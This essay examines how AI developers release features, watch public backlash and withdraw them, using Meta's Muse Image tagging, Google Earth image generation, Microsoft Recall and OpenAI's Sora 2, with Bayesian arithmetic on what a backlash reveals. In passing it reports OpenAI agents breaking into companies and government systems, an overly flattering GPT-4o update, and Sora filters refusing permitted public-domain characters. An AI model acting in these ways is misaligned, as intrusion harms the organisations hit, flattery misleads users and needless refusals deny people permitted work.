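# Public backlash as a way for AI developers to learn what people will accept

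## How companies release a feature, watch the reaction and withdraw it

In deploy-observe-retract, a company releases an AI feature to the public, watches how people react, and withdraws or changes the feature if the reaction is bad. Meta and Google each did this within days of a launch in the summer of 2026, and Stan (2026) described such reversals as an industry-wide pattern in *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*. Some developers defend the practice as the only reliable way to learn what a society wants from AI. Critics answer that the consequences fall on people who never agreed to take part, and that a burst of anger is a poor measure of what most people think. Much of this disagreement depends on how a release and its reversal go in practice, and the Meta case is a useful example.

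### Three days of Muse Image tagging

On July 7, 2026, Meta, which owns Instagram, announced an image generator called Muse Image. Most of its features were ordinary, such as restoring old family photos, erasing strangers from backgrounds and adding one of thirty new effects to an Instagram story. But users could also type the name of a public Instagram account into a prompt, and Meta's chatbot would use that account's photos to make a new picture. Meta later cut the text about this feature from its launch post, but Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos* quotes it. Meta suggested using the feature for event invitations and personalized graphics, and promised account holders "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time."

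They needed the setting because Meta had already turned the feature on for them. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), users could tag any adult's public account, and the account's owner got no notice. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* warned that opting out would not remove pictures people had already made. Some people could not find the setting on launch day, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Shuts Down AI Image Tool Following Backlash* (2026). The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* reports that a journalist at the technology site CNET took under a minute to put a colleague's face on a pirate, and that the colleague had no idea until someone told her.

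Instagram users began posting privacy complaints and instructions for opting out, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Amid criticism Meta reins in new AI tool* (2026). Organizations soon objected too. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members, and all other Instagram users, to switch the feature off. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* quotes the union's view that anything short of a clear opt-in was "an utter miscalculation of public sentiment". It also reports that the actor Hannah Einbinder urged people on Instagram to turn the feature off. Creative Artists Agency, which represents film stars and other performers, demanded documented consent before anyone used a person's likeness. Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, accused Meta of choosing "the creepiest possible path".

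Meta first responded that the tool had built-in protections against violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. This addressed what the pictures might show, but most of the organized objectors were complaining that nobody had asked the people in them. Alexandr Wang, who leads the Meta laboratory that built the model, told Axios that the company was getting a lot of feedback and was being "thoughtful about what the next steps for that product should be".

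On Friday, July 10, at 3:45 p.m. Pacific time, Meta added a note to the top of its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), saying it had removed the feature. The company wrote that it had meant to provide a useful creative tool and give people control over whether others could reference their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark". Meta kept the rest of the launch. Quartz (2026) reported that Muse Image kept running in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, and that the new Instagram filters still worked. SAG-AFTRA called the removal a "win".

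Meta's note is short, and the company did not publish how many people had complained, opted out, or used the feature and liked it, or which objection had persuaded it. Meta also chose a different remedy from the one the best-organized objectors had requested. Ticong (2026), in *Meta’s Muse Image Faces Backlash Over Instagram Consent*, quotes the talent agency's request that Meta make "protection the default on Muse Image, not the exception." The union also wanted an opt-in. Meta could have limited the tool to accounts whose owners had agreed, but it dropped the tool instead, so nobody found out whether the public would have accepted the version the critics proposed.

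### The three steps and their vocabulary

Deploying a feature means releasing a working version to the public, usually with some choice about who is included. Meta used an opt-out default, which includes people unless they act to exclude themselves, rather than an opt-in, which leaves them out until they agree. The choice matters for learning as well as for fairness, because it determines what a company can infer when people leave the setting unchanged.

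Observing means collecting whatever signs of the reaction reach the company. The most noticeable is a backlash, a burst of public objection to a release in posts, press coverage, cancellations, petitions or legal threats. Companies also have private records of who used a feature, how often and for what, but they rarely mention these in their public explanations.

A retraction is any reversal after release, from removing a feature entirely to changing its default or limiting it to fewer users. A company can retract one part of a product while it continues to promote the rest, as Meta did.

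A bystander is someone affected by an AI feature who does not use it and never agreed to its terms, and who may take no part in any of these steps. The CNET reporter's colleague is close to being one, but as an Instagram user she would have accepted the platform's general terms and could have found the switch. A friend who appears in someone else's holiday photos and has no Instagram account is fully a bystander, with no setting to change and little reason to have heard of the feature.

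A Google release three weeks later shows the observing step more clearly, because the company described some of what it had seen. On July 30, 2026, Google added its image generator, Nano Banana, to Google Earth, its satellite-imagery service. Users could zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026) describes the response from people who use such imagery to check reports of wars and atrocities. Henk van Ess, an open-source researcher (someone who investigates events using publicly available material), asked the tool for images of refugees at the Mexican border, a nuclear plant in Iran and a bombed hospital in Gaza. It refused none of these requests. NPR's reporters easily produced images of Kharg Island in Iran burning and the US Capitol flooded.

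One post by van Ess drew more than 2.4 million views and 1,200 reposts on X, according to The National's *Google Earth removes AI feature* (2026). Google first defended the tool, pointing out that every image carried a watermark that its other products could detect, but withdrew it a day after the launch. Engadget's *Google rolls back the needless AI generation tools* (2026) quotes Google as acknowledging that people "uniquely trust Google Earth for a reliable view of the world". Google said it had seen professionals using the feature for useful purposes, but also people sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules.

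Google had evidence that some people found the tool useful and others were alarmed by it, and it withdrew the tool within a day because of the alarm. Many of the people at risk were again bystanders. Google told Axios that generated images never appeared in the main Google Earth view for others to see (*Google yanks satellite image editor after deepfake outcry*, 2026). But anyone could take a screenshot, and people who had never used the tool could later come across a fake missile site on social media.

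### What a retraction can look like

The simplest way to withdraw a feature is to remove it, though the removal need not be permanent. Meta announced no plan to bring tagging back, but Google described its removal as a rollback while it worked on "stronger guardrails", so that feature could return.

A company can also keep a feature and change its terms, as Microsoft did with Recall. Recall is a Windows feature that periodically takes snapshots of the user's screen and stores them on the computer, so that the user can search for anything they have previously seen. Microsoft announced it on May 20, 2024, for a new line of PCs. Krebs on Security (2024), a security news site, reported that security experts likened Recall to a keylogger, a program that secretly records what a person types, and warned about how much sensitive material it would gather in one place. On June 7, Microsoft said Recall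 would stay off unless the user turned it on. The company also tightened the encryption and required users to prove they were present before they could view their snapshots.

Six days later Microsoft went further, postponing the wide preview of Recall planned for June 18 and limiting the feature at first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to try unfinished software (*Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, 2024).

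Recall fits the pattern except that Microsoft reversed course before release. Microsoft wrote that it had heard "a clear signal" before customers had the feature, so critics were responding to the announcement and to what experts could work out about the design. The case belongs here because the sequence of announcement, outcry and retreat is otherwise the same. It is also evidence that a company can sometimes find out that people will object to a feature without shipping it.

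Sometimes the unpopular change is the removal of a feature, and the company reverses it by restoring the feature. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users after they protested.

### Four things it resembles

Companies change released products all the time, and most of those changes are not retractions in the sense used here.

Companies most often withdraw a feature to fix a technical fault, where the product does something its makers did not intend. Muse Image tagging worked as Meta intended, but people objected to what it was designed to do. Some withdrawals are harder to classify. When OpenAI rolled back an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it withdrew behavior that users disliked and that it had not intended. Google also came close to describing a fault when it explained the Google Earth reversal, blaming images that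 broke its rules and promising better filters. Van Ess had a more fundamental objection. He told NPR that Google had built a tool for making fakes into a service that people rely on to expose them. Better filters would fix the problem Google described but would not address most of his objection.

An A/B test shows two versions of a product to different users and compares their behavior. The company decides in advance what to measure, such as how long people stay or how often they click, and users need not know about the test. A backlash never provides such a comparison. When Meta released tagging with an opt-out default, there was no second group of accounts with an opt-in default to compare. But an A/B test measures only what its designers chose to measure, normally the behavior of users, so it would have missed the effect on the colleague with the pirate face.

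In a staged release, a company gives a feature to a small group first and then to larger ones, and can stop at each stage. The main difference from releasing a feature, watching the reaction and withdrawing it is that the company plans the caution beforehand. Microsoft originally planned to offer a preview of Recall to every buyer of the new PCs, and switched to a staged release only after the outcry.

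A feature withdrawn on a regulator's order can look the same from outside as one withdrawn after a backlash, since in both cases the feature disappears and the company issues a short statement. But a company that obeys an order learns what the law requires, or what an official thinks it requires, which may not match what the public wants. Meta's public explanation cited feedback and no order, although Engadget's writer, who found the setting switched on in France, expected the feature to run into trouble under European privacy law. A company can also face public anger and official investigations at the same time, as xAI did when it limited the image tools of its chatbot Grok in January 2026.

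### Recent cases side by side

The table below lists reversals at three companies. Recall has two rows because Microsoft reversed itself twice. The last row covers AI-run profiles that Meta had on Facebook and Instagram, each with an invented persona, such as a retired textile businessman called "Grandpa Brian". According to Tech Edition's *Meta shuts down its AI-generated profiles after backlash*, Meta introduced them in September 2023.

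| Feature | Days until reversal | Main objectors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth image generation (2026) | 1 | Open-source investigators, journalists | Removed, pending stronger guardrails |
| Muse Image tagging (2026) | 3 | Instagram users, actors' union, talent agency, privacy groups | Removed; rest of Muse Image kept |
| Recall, on by default (2024) | 18, from announcement | Security experts | Off by default |
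| Recall, wide preview (2024) | 24, from announcement | Security experts | Postponed; volunteer testers first |
| Meta's AI-run profiles (2023) | Over a year | Facebook and Instagram users | Removed |

These cases were well publicized, not randomly sampled, so they cannot show how often or how quickly companies usually withdraw features. They also leave out features that annoyed people but stayed. Still, the objectors' column is suggestive, because security experts, investigators, a union and a talent agency all have a professional stake in the matter and experience in making themselves heard. They may have been right every time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* makes a serious case that Google damaged a tool that analysts and activists depend on, and that case does not depend on how many people noticed. But an objection can be correct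 without being widely shared, and a developer that claims it released a feature to find out what the public would accept has to establish whether most people share the objection.

By the evening of July 10, Meta knew that tagging had angered many people, some of them influential. The anger had several possible explanations. People might reject any AI picture of a real person made by a stranger, or they might mind only the opt-out default. They might have accepted the same tool from a company they trusted more. Or most Instagram users might have had no view because they never heard of the feature in the three days it existed. Each explanation would call for a different product next time. What does a company learn about public preferences when it releases a feature and withdraws it after a backlash?

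## The argument for finding out by releasing

Defenders of early release would answer that Meta learned in three days what no survey or internal review could have told it. They rarely set out the whole argument in one place, but parts of it appear in older writing on technology policy, in OpenAI's posts about safety and in the remarks of its chief executive, Sam Altman. At its strongest it has five premises:

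1. People cannot say what they will accept until they have met it. Someone who hears about a tool that puts strangers' faces into new pictures has to guess what the pictures look like, who will make them and how it feels to turn up in one.
2. Developers cannot foresee the reaction. They know the product far better than they know the public, and trouble often comes from uses that nobody on the team imagined.
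3. An early release shows the reaction while the stakes are low. Few people depend on the feature yet, and later versions will be more powerful.
4. The developer will act on what it sees.
5. Mistakes can be reversed. A company that runs a feature on its own servers can switch it off for everyone in an afternoon.

If all five claims hold, a developer that wants to know what people will accept should release early, watch the reaction and make corrections. The claims about ignorance rule out the alternatives, since a survey doesn't help if people cannot say what they will accept, and an internal review doesn't help if developers cannot guess. The claims about low stakes, responsiveness and reversal make the harm from learning this way seem tolerable.

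Hardly anyone disputes that release teaches a developer things it would otherwise learn late or never. Altman has gone further and said he knows of nothing else that works. His position depends on the claims about ignorance being true in almost every case, because a developer that has already heard an objection cannot say that release was the only way to discover it.

### The control dilemma and its relatives

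The British scholar David Collingridge described the control dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. Early release looks like a way out of the dilemma because it reveals the effects while the product is still easy to change.

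Collingridge had little faith in forecasting, so he advised decision-makers to favor choices that would stay easy to correct and to keep looking for signs of error. An app that runs on a company's own servers seems to fit that advice well. But a successful launch also starts to make the app harder to change, as Collingridge warned, because users form habits around a feature and resent losing it. A developer could easily lose some of its flexibility in the same week that it learns what people will accept.

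The philosopher Karl Popper made a related case for what he called piecemeal social engineering in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that because nobody can predict the results of remaking a whole society, reformers should change one institution at a time and compare what happened with what they expected. Developers tend to skip this comparison. A company can describe almost any outcome as a lesson if it has not written down beforehand what reaction it expects and what reaction would count as a rejection.

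Charles Lindblom, an American political scientist, came closest to the premise that people must experience something before they can judge it. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he argued that officials work out what they value as they choose among a few options that differ slightly from present practice, rather than ranking their values first and then picking the policy that serves them best. He expected this trial and error to produce mistakes, but relied on small steps to keep them correctable and on organized groups to speak up for interests the officials had neglected.

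The Dutch scholar Arie Rip applied similar thinking to public quarrels in a 1986 article, "Controversies as Informal Technology Assessment". A formal technology assessment is a study of a technology's likely effects, usually by experts for a government or parliament. Rip argued that controversies serve some of the same purposes informally. Opponents look for risks that promoters had little reason to look for, promoters have to answer them, and the dispute clarifies what is at issue. This is probably the best intellectual support for treating a backlash as information and not just as bad publicity. It also suggests that a company limits what it can learn when it withdraws a feature on the third day, as Meta did, because the learning comes from the exchange of claims and answers.

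Iyad Rahwan, a computer scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) that developers and governments could measure public reactions to AI automatically using sentiment analysis, in which software classifies the feeling expressed in text. He wanted ways for a whole society, not just a human operator, to supervise AI systems with broad effects. He thought sentiment analysis of social media could quantify how people react when AI systems commit moral violations and help gauge their readiness to accept new arrangements, though he granted that such methods have limitations.

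Two other passages in the same paper weaken the argument for release. Rahwan reports that he and his colleagues had collected more than 30 million decisions from the public about what driverless cars should do in ethical dilemmas, without having to put a car on the road. People might judge differently after a real crash, but they evidently have views about machines they have not encountered.

He also observed that human values and AI evolve together, and that a new capability can change what a society considers acceptable, sometimes irreversibly. His example was the change in privacy norms that followed smartphones and the internet. If he is right, a release partly shapes the values people use to judge it. A developer may welcome this as society adapting, but it cannot also present the public's reaction as a neutral measure of what people wanted before the release.

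### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment, meaning that it releases successive AI systems early so that the company and society can learn from their use. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) gives OpenAI's most concrete evidence for this policy. It describes two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3, an early language model. The company had worried most about disinformation campaigns. Earlier campaigns had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of the text GPT-3 would produce. A pilot study then showed that such limits had little effect on rule-breaking. OpenAI caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model, some for purposes it had barely planned for, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

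This is good evidence that developers are bad at predicting misuse. It is weaker evidence of what the public will accept, because a company can find spam in its own records without any outcry. And OpenAI learned these lessons from a cautious release. GPT-3 began as a private beta, and the company reviewed what customers planned to build and limited how much they could use it.

A year later, in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), OpenAI put more emphasis on how society learns. It repeated that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and added that society needs time to adjust and that everyone affected by AI should have a significant say in how it develops. It also said that iterative deployment had brought people into the discussion more effectively than if they had never used the tools. That seems plausible, since ChatGPT surely started more conversations about AI than any white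 paper. But people who join the discussion because a product has been released had no say in the decision to release it.

OpenAI made this argument most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025. It contrasted two ways that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work, might arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden leap, developers can only practice for it, and should treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI said it had taken that approach in 2019, when it initially withheld its language model GPT-2. If progress is continuous, each system gives developers practice for the next one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

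OpenAI allowed for exceptions when a model's risks outweighed its benefits. It might then test the model in a secure setting, restrict it to trusted users, or release only tools that the AI had developed. But the general argument for learning by releasing depends on each release being a small change, which Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes, but that some new systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

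By late 2026 the company had much more serious failures to explain, because its AI agents had broken into several companies and government systems. Altman still made the same argument at the DealBook Summit in New York on November 18. He called these incidents part of a learning process and said that confronting reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times story. But he also told the summit that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted", according to Katz's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (2026).

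Meanwhile, OpenAI's written policy had moved toward requiring safety evidence in advance. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. On the day of the summit, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes separate safeguards for research, for use by its own staff and for public release.

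These positions are compatible if release is a way to learn only about tolerable failures. Altman made roughly that distinction in an October interview covered in TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things"* (2026). He said the world should accept some bad things while society works out how to be resilient, but he did not accept catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control over AI. So OpenAI has already narrowed the claim that only release works, at least for the worst dangers. Altman still defends it for less serious matters, which clearly include whether people will put up with a video app.

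### Sora 2: two backlashes in about a week

OpenAI released the Sora app on September 30, 2025. It offered an endless feed of ten-second videos, which users made by describing them to a model called Sora 2. Although users needed an invitation, the app reached the top of Apple's App Store rankings in its first week. OpenAI has since closed it.

The app let users create an AI version of themselves, which OpenAI called a cameo, and other people could put it in videos only with permission. Copyrighted characters were allowed by default, unless the owner asked OpenAI to block them. Users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants in a Nazi uniform and of Altman grilling Pikachu. Talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out, according to Cartoon Brew, an animation news site.

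Late on Friday, October 3, Altman announced a reversal. Owners would get finer control over their characters, under a rule closer to the opt-in for faces, and OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who let their characters appear. He wrote that the company had discussed this at length before launch, but that with a product out "we can do more than just theorize".

Altman's post came three days before the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big film studios, issued its statement on the Monday. Gizmodo's *You Can’t Use Copyrighted Characters in OpenAI’s Sora Anymore* nevertheless presents the change as a quick response to the association. Altman attributed the change to conversations with stakeholders, so at least some of what OpenAI learned seems to have come from direct contact, which it could also have had in September.

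That Monday, reporters at OpenAI's developer conference asked Altman about the reversal. According to Field's report for The Verge, *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama* (2025), he said that people had responded differently to the actual product than to the theory of it, and that video "felt more different to images than people expected". He added that people pay no attention when OpenAI talks about its technology, only when it releases something, so society and technology had to go through a "co-evolution". "I believe that works," he said, "and I actually don't know anything else that works."

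By then the new limits had produced their own backlash. Users complained on X and Reddit that they could no longer make clips of their favorite characters, and one wrote that playing with copyrighted material was "the only reason this app was so fun". Others objected to filters that blocked more than the rule required. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reports that the app also refused characters in the public domain, such as Steamboat Willie, and a request for Dracula in Paris. Altman told reporters that most criticism from users was now that Sora was "way too restrictive", and that OpenAI would find ways to allow more over time.

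### Did OpenAI need a launch to find this out?

Many critics thought the first backlash was predictable. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Furor over Sora “opt out” for copyright owners* (2025) pointed to a pattern in OpenAI's earlier launches. In May 2024 the company released a ChatGPT voice that sounded like the actor Scarlett Johansson, then withdrew it after she objected. In March 2025 its image generator caused controversy by producing large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli.

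Sora in particular had drawn warnings. Artists testing an earlier version protested against OpenAI in November 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that artists had been raising copyright concerns about generative AI for several years. Film studios had recently sued other makers of AI image and video generators. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told CNBC that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" (*AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble*, 2025), a risk that anyone with ordinary legal knowledge could see. Creative Bloq, a design publication, found it incredible that Altman had not expected controversy.

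OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, insisted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Legal Chief Moves Nimbly When Copyright Backlash Hits* (2025) that the process had been deliberate and that OpenAI had consulted rights holders both before and after the release. This may be the most awkward fact for the company's defenders, because if it is true, OpenAI was already talking to the people most likely to object. Chang did not describe what they said, but it is hard to believe that companies with copyright suits under way needed to see outputs such as SpongeBob in a Nazi uniform to form an opinion about an opt-out default.

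So neither claim about ignorance holds for the central objection. Copyright owners could say in advance what they would reject, and OpenAI could have predicted their objection.

The best defense of releasing Sora first is that OpenAI could predict an objection but not its strength or details. Altman's account partly supports this. He said that the app became popular faster than the company had planned for, and that many rights holders were excited about fan-made videos but wanted "a lot more controls". A studio's lawyers would probably not have volunteered that before launch. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* makes a similar point, that releasing before any agreement let creators see the potential market before deciding their approach. It also compares the launch to the "ask forgiveness, not permission" habits of Napster and Uber. The evidence that rights holders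 were enthusiastic is thin, though, because it comes from Altman, who had good reason to stress it and gave no numbers.

The cameos are a much better example. Altman had expected people to want their AI likeness either public or private. Instead, many were happy for strangers to use it, provided it did not say things they found offensive. OpenAI then let users attach written instructions, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary". As Lindblom described, people worked out what they valued while making a specific choice. A questionnaire offering only "public" and "private" would have missed this preference, although a good interviewer might have found it.

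But OpenAI learned this from cameos, which were the opt-in part of Sora. That experience supports releasing a product to willing users, but not including everyone else's characters by default. A defender could fairly answer that an opt-in launch would have had few famous characters, so nobody would have discovered how much people enjoyed using them. However, a trial with even one willing studio would have shown some of that demand without OpenAI first taking characters from unwilling studios.

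The second backlash is harder to interpret. It revealed that users and owners wanted incompatible things, which consultation with studios might have hidden. But OpenAI had created some of that conflict. Users who had spent several days making Pikachu videos were angry at losing them, and fewer would probably have protested if the app had never offered Pikachu. Rahwan's remark about values and technology evolving together applies here within a single week, since OpenAI learned what its users wanted after the release had changed what they were used to.

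Some critics doubted that OpenAI was trying to learn about preferences at all. TechCrunch's *The fixer’s dilemma* argues that moving from opt-out to opt-in was "testing how much you can get away with" rather than iteration. The Decoder, an AI news site, suggested that the quick reversal might mean the company had been checking how people would react to normalizing copyright infringement. Neither gives evidence of OpenAI's intent. Chang denied a related accusation, saying the opt-out was "absolutely not a press stunt".

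The motive matters less than it seems to. A company that tests limits does learn which groups will push back and how fast. That is knowledge about acceptance, meaning whether people tolerate something, for whatever reason. If the studios had been poorer or less organized, OpenAI might have seen little reaction and concluded that the opt-out default was fine, even though the same objections would still have applied.

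### Who has to prove what

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the March 2025 post but objected to its account of GPT-2. He does not oppose learning from release, and was the first listed author of OpenAI's 2022 post on the lessons of GPT-3.

OpenAI had attributed its caution over GPT-2 in 2019 to an outdated belief that AGI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who had been closely involved, disputed this in posts that Nolan quotes. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, that many security experts had thanked it for doing so, and that none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. On his account, the GPT-2 release was an early case of iterative deployment, and OpenAI was now treating it as a mistake that iterative deployment had corrected.

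He thought the rewriting mattered because it shifted the burden of proof. It seemed to him to imply that concerns were alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that without such evidence developers should "just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

Defenders of release reasonably answer that harms are easy to predict and that the predictions are often wrong. A developer that waited until nobody could imagine an objection would never release anything. Many academic researchers said in 2019 that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and the company published the full model within months. The GPT-3 evidence also supports this answer, since OpenAI's worst fears about disinformation were a poor guide to what people did with the model.

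But this answer works best for dangers that nobody can check without a release. The control dilemma is about not knowing a technology's effects, so it gives a developer no reason to discount effects that people have already described. Before Sora 2, OpenAI had seen the lawsuits, the artists' protest and two earlier controversies of its own, and it still launched with an opt-out default. Three days of videos then led it to change the rule. A company that treats objections as theoretical until after launch will keep concluding that it had to release the product to learn.

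Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, described OpenAI's approach to Nolan as "reckless experimenting on the public". The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed conditions under which such experiments could be acceptable. Brundage makes a narrower point that does not depend on calling a launch an experiment. With GPT-2, OpenAI took warnings seriously before releasing the model, then released it and learned from it, all in the same year.

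## How much a backlash tells a developer

When a new feature angers thousands of people, the developer has to work out what their anger indicates about everyone else. As with any evidence, the developer can ask what else could have produced the complaints. The next three examples use numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy.

### One count and two unknown rates

Suppose 10 million people come across a feature and 6,000 of them complain in public. Perhaps 60% of the 10 million object, and one objector in a thousand posts about it. Or perhaps only 10% object, and six objectors in a thousand post:

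- 10,000,000 × 60% × 0.1% = 6,000
- 10,000,000 × 10% × 0.6% = 6,000

A developer that receives 6,000 complaints can't tell from the count alone whether it has offended a clear majority of people or only one person in ten. The count gives only the product of two rates, the share of people who object and the share of objectors who post. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A bigger backlash doesn't solve it, because 60,000 complaints could also come from either share of objectors if they were ten times as likely to post.

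City governments face the same problem with fallen trees and potholes. In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022) proved that a city cannot separate how often problems occur from how often residents report them if it only counts the problems reported. They solved this by using repeat calls. The first call about a fallen tree shows that the tree is down, and later calls about the same tree show how readily people in that area report it. Dividing the number of later calls by the time the city spent waiting for them gives the reporting rate. If later calls come every two days on average, trees of that kind probably lie there for about two days before anyone calls. Using this method, Liu and colleagues estimated that people report comparable tree problems in downtown Manhattan at three times the rate they do in Queens.

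The method does not work well for a backlash because it needs several people to be able to report the same thing, such as a fallen tree, and only the person who has an objection can report it. A developer could count repeat reports of the same fake picture, but that would show how readily people report pictures, not how many dislike the feature. To learn how many dislike it, the developer needs an outside estimate of one of the two rates, though a crude one would do. Asking 100 randomly chosen people who have encountered the feature should normally be enough to tell 60% from 10%.

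The number of posts in a backlash can overstate how many people are involved, because one person can post many times. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) collected 1,482 posts under the hashtag #keep4o, which users adopted in August 2025 to protest against OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four each. The people who post may also differ from those who stay quiet.

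### How far a storm should change a developer's mind

A backlash is still useful evidence. Backlashes are presumably more common when most people object, so seeing one should make a developer think it more likely that most people do. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the size of the change.

Say the developer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that most people object. If they do, a storm follows 60% of the time. If they do not, a storm still follows 20% of the time, because a determined minority can raise one without much help. Now imagine 100 releases like this:

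| | Storm | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people object | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Most people do not object | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Most people object to 18 of the 32 releases that cause a backlash. A backlash therefore raises the probability that most people object from 30% to 56%, only a little better than even. A quiet launch lowers it to 18%, because most people object to 12 of the 68 quiet releases without the developer hearing about it.

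How much a backlash tells a developer depends heavily on how often backlashes follow features that most people would accept. If organized groups could provoke a backlash against 55% of those features, a backlash would raise the developer's estimate of the chance that most people reject a feature only from 30% to 32%. If only 5% of them drew a backlash, the estimate would rise to 84%. The developer cannot learn this rate from the backlash alone. It would have to review its past launches, including those that drew no backlash, and find out what people actually thought of them.

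### What the information is worth

A 56% chance that most people object can still be a good reason to withdraw a feature, depending on how bad each mistake would be. For now, a feature counts as unacceptable if most people object to it. Suppose keeping an acceptable feature is worth +10 to everyone affected, keeping an unacceptable one is worth −30, and withdrawing either is worth 0.

With no further evidence, keeping the feature is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so the developer should not release it. If the developer instead releases it and withdraws it after any backlash, it keeps the feature only when there is no backlash, and the average result is 0.56 × 10 − 0.12 × 30 = 2.0. The backlash is therefore worth 2.0, on the generous assumption that the feature does no harm before the developer withdraws it. If unacceptable features had already done a third of their damage by then, the expected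 loss would be 0.18 × 10 = 1.8, leaving a gain of only 0.2.

By comparison, a pre-release survey that is right 90% of the time would approve 63 of the 70 acceptable features and 3 of the 30 unacceptable ones. It would therefore be worth 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 30 = 5.4, minus the cost of the survey.

With these payoffs, a survey needs to be right only about 69% of the time to match the backlash. It could therefore still do so even if 90% is far too generous, as defenders of early release will argue on the grounds that people cannot judge features they have not used. That objection may be right. The backlash correctly indicates whether a feature is acceptable in 74 cases out of 100, but it misses 12 of the 30 unacceptable features, and those are the more serious mistakes.

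So far the developer has counted everyone's losses as its own. Suppose instead that it bears only 10 of the loss of 30, and the rest falls on other people, such as bystanders whose faces appear in pictures. Keeping the feature is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = +4 to the developer, so it would release the feature without asking anybody.

| Policy | Value counting all the harm | Value to a developer that bears a third of it |
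|---|---|---|
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release and keep regardless | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| Release, withdraw if there is a storm | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Survey first, release if favorable | 5.4 | 6.0 |

This developer gains only 0.4 from heeding the backlash, compared with 2.0 from the survey. But since it was going to release anyway, the backlash costs it nothing to collect, whereas somebody has to pay for a survey and wait for the results. It could sincerely conclude that releasing and watching is the sensible way to learn, even though the survey is worth 3.4 more than the backlash when everyone's losses count. If its share of the harm fell below about 7.8, it would do best to keep the feature despite the backlash, so the backlash would be of no use to it.

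The same arithmetic sometimes gives a developer better reasons to keep a feature. A developer with good evidence that only 5% of such features are unacceptable should still put the chance that this one is unacceptable at 14% after a backlash. With the original payoffs, including all the harm, keeping the feature is better whenever that chance is below 25%. A company that withdraws every feature that draws a backlash will withdraw some that most people would have been glad to have.

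### Expert Review went unnoticed for months

These calculations assume that the people who might object have met the feature. With Expert Review, most of them had not.

Grammarly, a writing assistant with over 40 million users, announced Expert Review on August 18, 2025, as one of eight AI agents. In the launch release, the company promised feedback tailored to the user's field but did not mention that it would carry real people's names. Users who pasted in their writing got suggestions "inspired by" figures such as the novelist Stephen King and the psychologist Steven Pinker, none of whom appear to have given permission. Grammarly began offering its new document editor and agents to business and education customers on November 5, according to a note added to its announcement (Grammarly, 2025).

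At least one reviewer had noticed the names by then. Barker (2025), in *Grammarly Revisited*, a review for Carleton College dated October 29, called the tool "truly bizarre". Its feedback on Barker's old philosophy paper included a suggestion supposedly inspired by John Dewey, who died in 1952. Barker complained that the advice was generic but did not ask whether the experts had agreed. Barker did care about consent, since the same review warned that Grammarly's grading tool might use information about instructors that others had uploaded without the instructors' permission.

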